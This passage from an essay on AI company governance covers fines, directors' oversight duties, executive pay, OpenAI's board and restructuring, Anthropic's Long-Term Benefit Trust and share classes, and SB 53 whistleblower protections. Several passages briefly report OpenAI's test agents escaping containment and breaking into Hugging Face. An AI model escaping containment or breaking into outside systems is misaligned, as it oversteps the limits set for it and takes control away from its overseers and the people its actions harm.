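Penalties have since grown, but Meta's revenue has grown about as fast. In August 2026 Meta settled with states over children's safety on its platforms for $18 billion, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. That is again about 9 percent of a year's revenue, based on 2025.

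A fine's deterrent effect also depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule, which revenue doesn't measure well. In the worked example, a fine of 9 percent of revenue would cost the company $9 million. Skipping the precaution is worth $28 million a year, so the company would skip it even if it knew it would be fined every year. The same fine would be more than enough to deter a company that gained very little from its violations.

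The 2019 order was meant to change how Facebook made decisions. It set up an independent privacy committee on the board and required the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify every quarter that the company was complying. Chopra voted against it. He argued that the violations came from an advertising business that made more money the more it knew about people, and that the order left that business unchanged.

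## Can corporate governance change what an AI company rewards?

Chopra's objection to the 2019 order against Facebook applies to much of corporate governance. Governance can change who can dismiss managers, what directors must find out and how the company pays its executives, but customers and investors still pay for the same things.

Suppose the chief executive in the worked example receives 1 percent of the company's net gain. The executive earns $850,000 a year by skipping the $40 million precaution and $570,000 by taking it, so a bonus of just over $280,000 would make taking it pay more. That bonus is small compared with the $120 million of harm it would prevent, but the precaution would also cost shareholders $28 million a year. Directors elected by shareholders have little reason to offer such a bonus, so who chooses the directors matters more than how the bonus is designed.

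### Who chooses the directors

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and the directors appoint the chief executive. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company did not want to rely on this arrangement. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over harm it does to them, but the general public has no contract with it and cannot charge it for harm. Anthropic expects ordinary governance to serve outsiders less well as this harm grows.

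Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of this kind of company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis compares this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He says Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation, he says, could have weighed other considerations.

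The status lets directors be cautious but does little to force them to be. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where outsiders cannot sue to enforce the balancing duty. Shareholders can, but in a listed company they need to hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, gives the closing share price on November 20 as $88.91, so about 22,500 shares would be enough. Many funds could meet that threshold, but a fund that wants higher profits has no reason to sue a company for pursuing them.

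### Directors' duty to look for danger

Directors also have a duty to watch for serious risks. This is called the Caremark duty, after the health-care company in the leading Delaware case from 1996. Directors breach the duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings such risks to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore its warnings. Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf must prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving carelessness, so most of these suits fail.

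In September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, let Boeing's shareholders pursue their claims over the 737 MAX. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly and had no channel for receiving employees' safety complaints. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise and an ombudsperson for employees. The door plug blew out less than two years after the court approved the settlement, so any lessons the board had learned had not changed work in the factory enough to prevent it.

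The Caremark duty protects the company, so it is most useful when a danger will eventually hurt the company too. The MAX crashes, for instance, cost Boeing more than $20 billion. In the worked example, however, skipping the precaution leaves the company better off, so its shareholders have no loss to recover.

Delaware courts are more willing to hold directors liable for ignoring breaches of the law than for misjudging business risks. In 2009, one dismissed most of a suit claiming that Citigroup's directors should have seen the danger in subprime mortgages. Safety laws can therefore indirectly strengthen directors' duty of oversight. California's SB 53 penalizes a large AI developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework, and directors who knowingly let that happen would be easier to sue.

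But shareholders need evidence of what the directors knew. The Boeing plaintiffs relied on internal documents that Delaware law let them demand before suing. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed that right, mostly to formal board materials.

### Bonuses and clawbacks

A board that does want a safer company can tie executives' pay to safety and adopt a clawback, which lets the company take back pay after misconduct or a bad outcome. If the chief executive in the example loses the whole $850,000 whenever someone discovers the missing precaution, the executive is better off taking the precaution once the chance of discovery is above about one in three. If the harm may not appear until the executive has left, the company would have to hold back the pay for years or be able to recover it later.

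Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor found that the share of S&P 500 companies tying executives' pay to social or environmental targets rose from 12 percent in 2004 to 37 percent in 2013. Companies that adopted such targets later reduced their emissions and developed more green technology, compared with companies that did not. This is encouraging, but companies choose when to adopt targets and may do so when they already plan to improve.

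The evidence on clawbacks is less favorable. Lilian Chan and colleagues compared US companies that had voluntarily adopted clawbacks for misstated accounts with similar companies that had not. After adoption, managers relied less on accounting adjustments to inflate reported profits and more on business decisions such as cutting research. The total amount of manipulation did not fall. This was a regrettable substitution inside the company, because the clawback covered one method but did not remove the managers' reason for manipulating profits.

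Safety bonuses can also reward the wrong thing. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year the rig exploded and killed 11 people. The company justified the bonuses by saying it had achieved its best safety record ever by its own measures, which gave a lot of weight to how often accidents happened. An AI company that based bonuses on the number of incidents could make the same mistake, and it would also give managers a reason not to find them. Paying managers for completing tests and fixing problems would avoid some of this, although they could then run easy tests.

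The rest of a chief executive's pay may matter more than the bonus. Adam Wowak and colleagues found in 2015 that companies had more product-safety problems when their chief executives received more of their pay in stock options, which gain value when the share price rises but cannot fall below zero. The link was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives, perhaps because their own reputations depended more on the company.

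A clawback also works only if the board is willing to use it. Wells Fargo's board cancelled or recovered more than $130 million of pay from the bank's former chief executive and its former head of retail banking, but only after regulators had exposed the fake customer accounts. Since December 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to recover execut
bonuses that were based on financial statements they later had to correct. No similar rule requires them to recover bonuses from an executive who released a dangerous product.

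### Personal duties for senior managers

Britain has tried making individual managers answerable to a regulator. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators often could not establish which banker had been responsible for a failure. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. Regulators can punish a manager whose area breaks the rules if that manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

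The Prudential Regulation Authority, which helps run the regime, evaluated it in 2020. About 95 percent of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on how individuals behaved. But the firms knew their regulator was asking, and the evaluation could not compare them with similar banks outside the regime. The survey is fairly good evidence that managers noticed the rules, but much weaker evidence that banks became safer.

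Regulators have rarely imposed fines under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 they fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over a failed computer migration that locked many customers out of their accounts. The small number of fines could mean that managers take more care, or that cases are hard to prove. In July 2025 the government proposed halving the regime's burden on firms.

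An AI version of the financial regime could require a developer to name the executive responsible for keeping test systems contained. After the Hugging Face breach, investigators would then have known whose decisions to examine first. The requirement would also help against drift, because the executive would have to show a regulator what steps they took and could not rely on a year without accidents as proof. However, the financial regime works partly because managers need a regulator's approval to hold their jobs, and no AI regulator has the power to approve or reject executives.

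### OpenAI's board

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI was then a business controlled by a nonprofit, whose directors had formal authority over the company and no duty to maximize profits.

After OpenAI's directors removed Altman, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis had put that sale in doubt. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

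*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety. The episode therefore does not show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model, but it does show that the right to dismiss a chief executive is worth little if the staff would rather follow the chief executive. The directors also explained themselves very badly, which made it easy for employees to assume the worst. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and a board that learns about products this way can hardly judge whether they are safe.

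In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to block the change, and they obtained several conditions:

- The foundation appoints and can remove every director of the business.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' returns.
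- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

These conditions address what the company rewards more directly than a fine would. A director who delays a risky model no longer has to justify the delay to shareholders. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the business's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, can observe the business's board but not vote on it.

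Altman, or someone he designates, still decides first whether a model is safe to release, so the committee has to notice a problem and step in. It had held its new powers for about nine months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A power to halt releases would not have stopped an internal test, although the committee could have demanded better testing procedures. California's lawsuit may reveal whether anyone told the committee's members about the earlier escapes.

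### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose most of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
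| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

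Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust fills four, and the founders control the general vote that fills the other three. Public investors cannot outvote the founders even if they all agree. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most founders cannot agree how to use their share of the vote, it is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders lose that share once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, a traditional defense against takeovers.

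This protects Anthropic well against impatient shareholders. A hedge fund that wanted faster releases could not elect any directors. But this protection benefits the public only if the people who hold the power use it for safety.

The trust's power is real but indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a dangerous release against the chief executive's wishes, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them. The board would then have to overrule the chief executive, and employees would have to go along with it. OpenAI's board failed at this last step. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly required executives to defer to the board on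 whether to release a model.

Even the trust's majority can lapse. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May and that his seat was still empty in early October. During those months the trust's appointees held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could generally break a tie. The trustees could have filled the seat themselves, so the gap came from delay, not from a weakness in their legal rights.

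Existing trustees choose new ones for renewable one-year terms. Zinner reports that they must first notify the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee under a stock-exchange exemption that applies because the trust controls the board. The notice gives management a chance to object, but not a veto. The first trustees in 2023 included Christiano, who now serves on OpenAI's foundation. By October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They may be good at spotting a badly run company, which is the more relevant skill for an organizational hazard, but they would depend on others for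 technical judgments.

### How the trust can be changed

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust, described three ways to amend it. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also do so, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time.

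Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe", because the structure was an experiment and the trustees might use their power badly. That worry is reasonable, since nobody elects the trustees and they could damage the company without losing any money themselves. But the failsafe also works against trustees who use their power bravely.

After the 2026 filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees have a say through Class E stock, which they lose if they join a competitor. The founders therefore can't overrule the trust without employees' support, which is a valuable check if employees care more about safety than the founders do. But a popular chief executive backed by staff defeated OpenAI's board, and at Anthropic the same alliance would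 have a legal way to overrule the trust.

Outsiders could not read the trust agreement until Anthropic published it as an exhibit to the filing. Before then, loops could only presume that it gave shareholders a way to dissolve the trust. Selling shares to the public, which many people expected to weaken the company's safeguards, also made them easier to examine.

### What departing staff can tell us

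Employees may know that a safeguard has failed long before a trustee does. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that he warned AI could wipe out humanity and said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. Speaking for himself and not the company, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction above 10 percent within a decade but considered current models low-risk.

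David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

The two resignations are evidence of different things. Coxon's warning about extinction is mainly a forecast about the technology, and an insider at one company may know little more about that than other experts. Robinson's complaint is about how a company works, and the person who writes its safety reports is well placed to compare them with the company's actual practice. The complaint is also consistent with what Jan Leike wrote when he resigned as a leader of OpenAI's alignment work in May 2024, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

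However, people who leave in protest are not a random sample of employees. Even at a well-run company of 5,000 people, about five will resign in protest each year if one in a thousand objects strongly enough to do so. Those who stay may be content, or may be afraid of losing shares worth millions of dollars. The claim that a company is "broken" is also hard to check. A statement that a named manager overruled a particular warning on a particular date would be far more useful, because a court or regulator could ask for the records. But former employees often cannot make such a statement publicly without breaching confidentiality.

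In its exit agreements, OpenAI used to threaten to take away shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. After the news website Vox exposed this in May 2024, Altman apologized and OpenAI dropped the practice.

### Whistleblowers under SB 53

California's SB 53 protects some current workers at developers of the most advanced AI models who raise concerns. A developer may not punish or silence them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

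A large developer must also let these employees report concerns anonymously, update them monthly on its response, and inform its directors and officers of the concerns at least quarterly. The quarterly updates resemble the reporting that Boeing's board lacked. They also make it harder for directors to say later that nobody told them, which would help shareholders bring a Caremark claim.

If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

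SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes contractors, as well as engineers on other teams who see something alarming. California's general whistleblower law protects people who report suspected lawbreaking, but many dangerous decisions in AI break no law. The 50-person threshold also leaves out most of the harms in the chatbot cases, and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press.

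It also offers no reward, which may matter a great deal. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees exposed 17 percent of them. In health care, where whistleblowers can receive part of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, but the gap is large. Among the whistleblowers the researchers could identify, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly, and an AI researcher with valuable shares has even more to lose.

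### Can money overpower a safeguard?

The main reason to doubt all these safeguards is that the people who benefit from moving fast have many ways around them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the filing, warns that after OpenAI's crisis it is dangerous to assume that real power in an AI company matches its formal structure.

Investors without votes can still have influence. Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of Anthropic, all in non-voting stock. They also sell computing power to Anthropic and help finance the company. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, and $70.7 billion of that falls due within a year. Zinner points out that such contracts are not evidence that any supplier has used them to apply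 pressure. Even without such pressure, the need to meet these commitments could discourage directors from holding back a profitable model.

The founders and staff have large stakes too. Each founder holds about 240 million shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the November 20 price. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent, which would still leave each of them about $4 billion. The pledge weakens the financial motive for haste but doesn't address the belief, which may be sincere, that the world is safer if their company stays ahead.

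That belief is hard to dismiss when a company has rivals. As in the two-company example, a company that becomes careful when its rivals do not may lose most of its gain and prevent little harm, so even a conscientious trustee could decide not to intervene. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow the development of advanced AI unless the rest of the industry does too.

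These arguments are strong against the idea that a trust or a committee will make a company give up its main source of income, but weaker against more modest uses, such as a 30-day hold on a release. That hold costs the hypothetical company about $7 million, a quarter of what the precaution costs it each year. Executives and employees who would revolt against a cancelled product might put up with a month's delay, which is long enough to repeat a test or bring in an outside expert. It also gives directors time to gather support and explain themselves, which OpenAI's board did not do in 2023.

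Governance structure can also give people information they would otherwise not get. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain major actions, which loops says include transferring a sufficiently capable model. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, though the company may refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential data. If trustees had similar rights at OpenAI and used them, they could have asked about the first few escaped agents instead of learning about Hugging Face from the news.

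Disclosure rules can change how companies behave without giving anyone new power to punish them. A 2010 US law required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public on a government website. Hans Christensen and colleagues compared these companies' mines with mines the rule did not cover. Safety citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, while productivity fell by about 1 percent. Managers apparently took more care once investors saw the figures.

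The mine owners had to publish their figures, but much of what an AI company tells its trustees and directors stays private. A trustee or outside director who learns of a danger and cannot persuade the board can resign, but would have little protection for taking the evidence to a regulator, because SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only employees.
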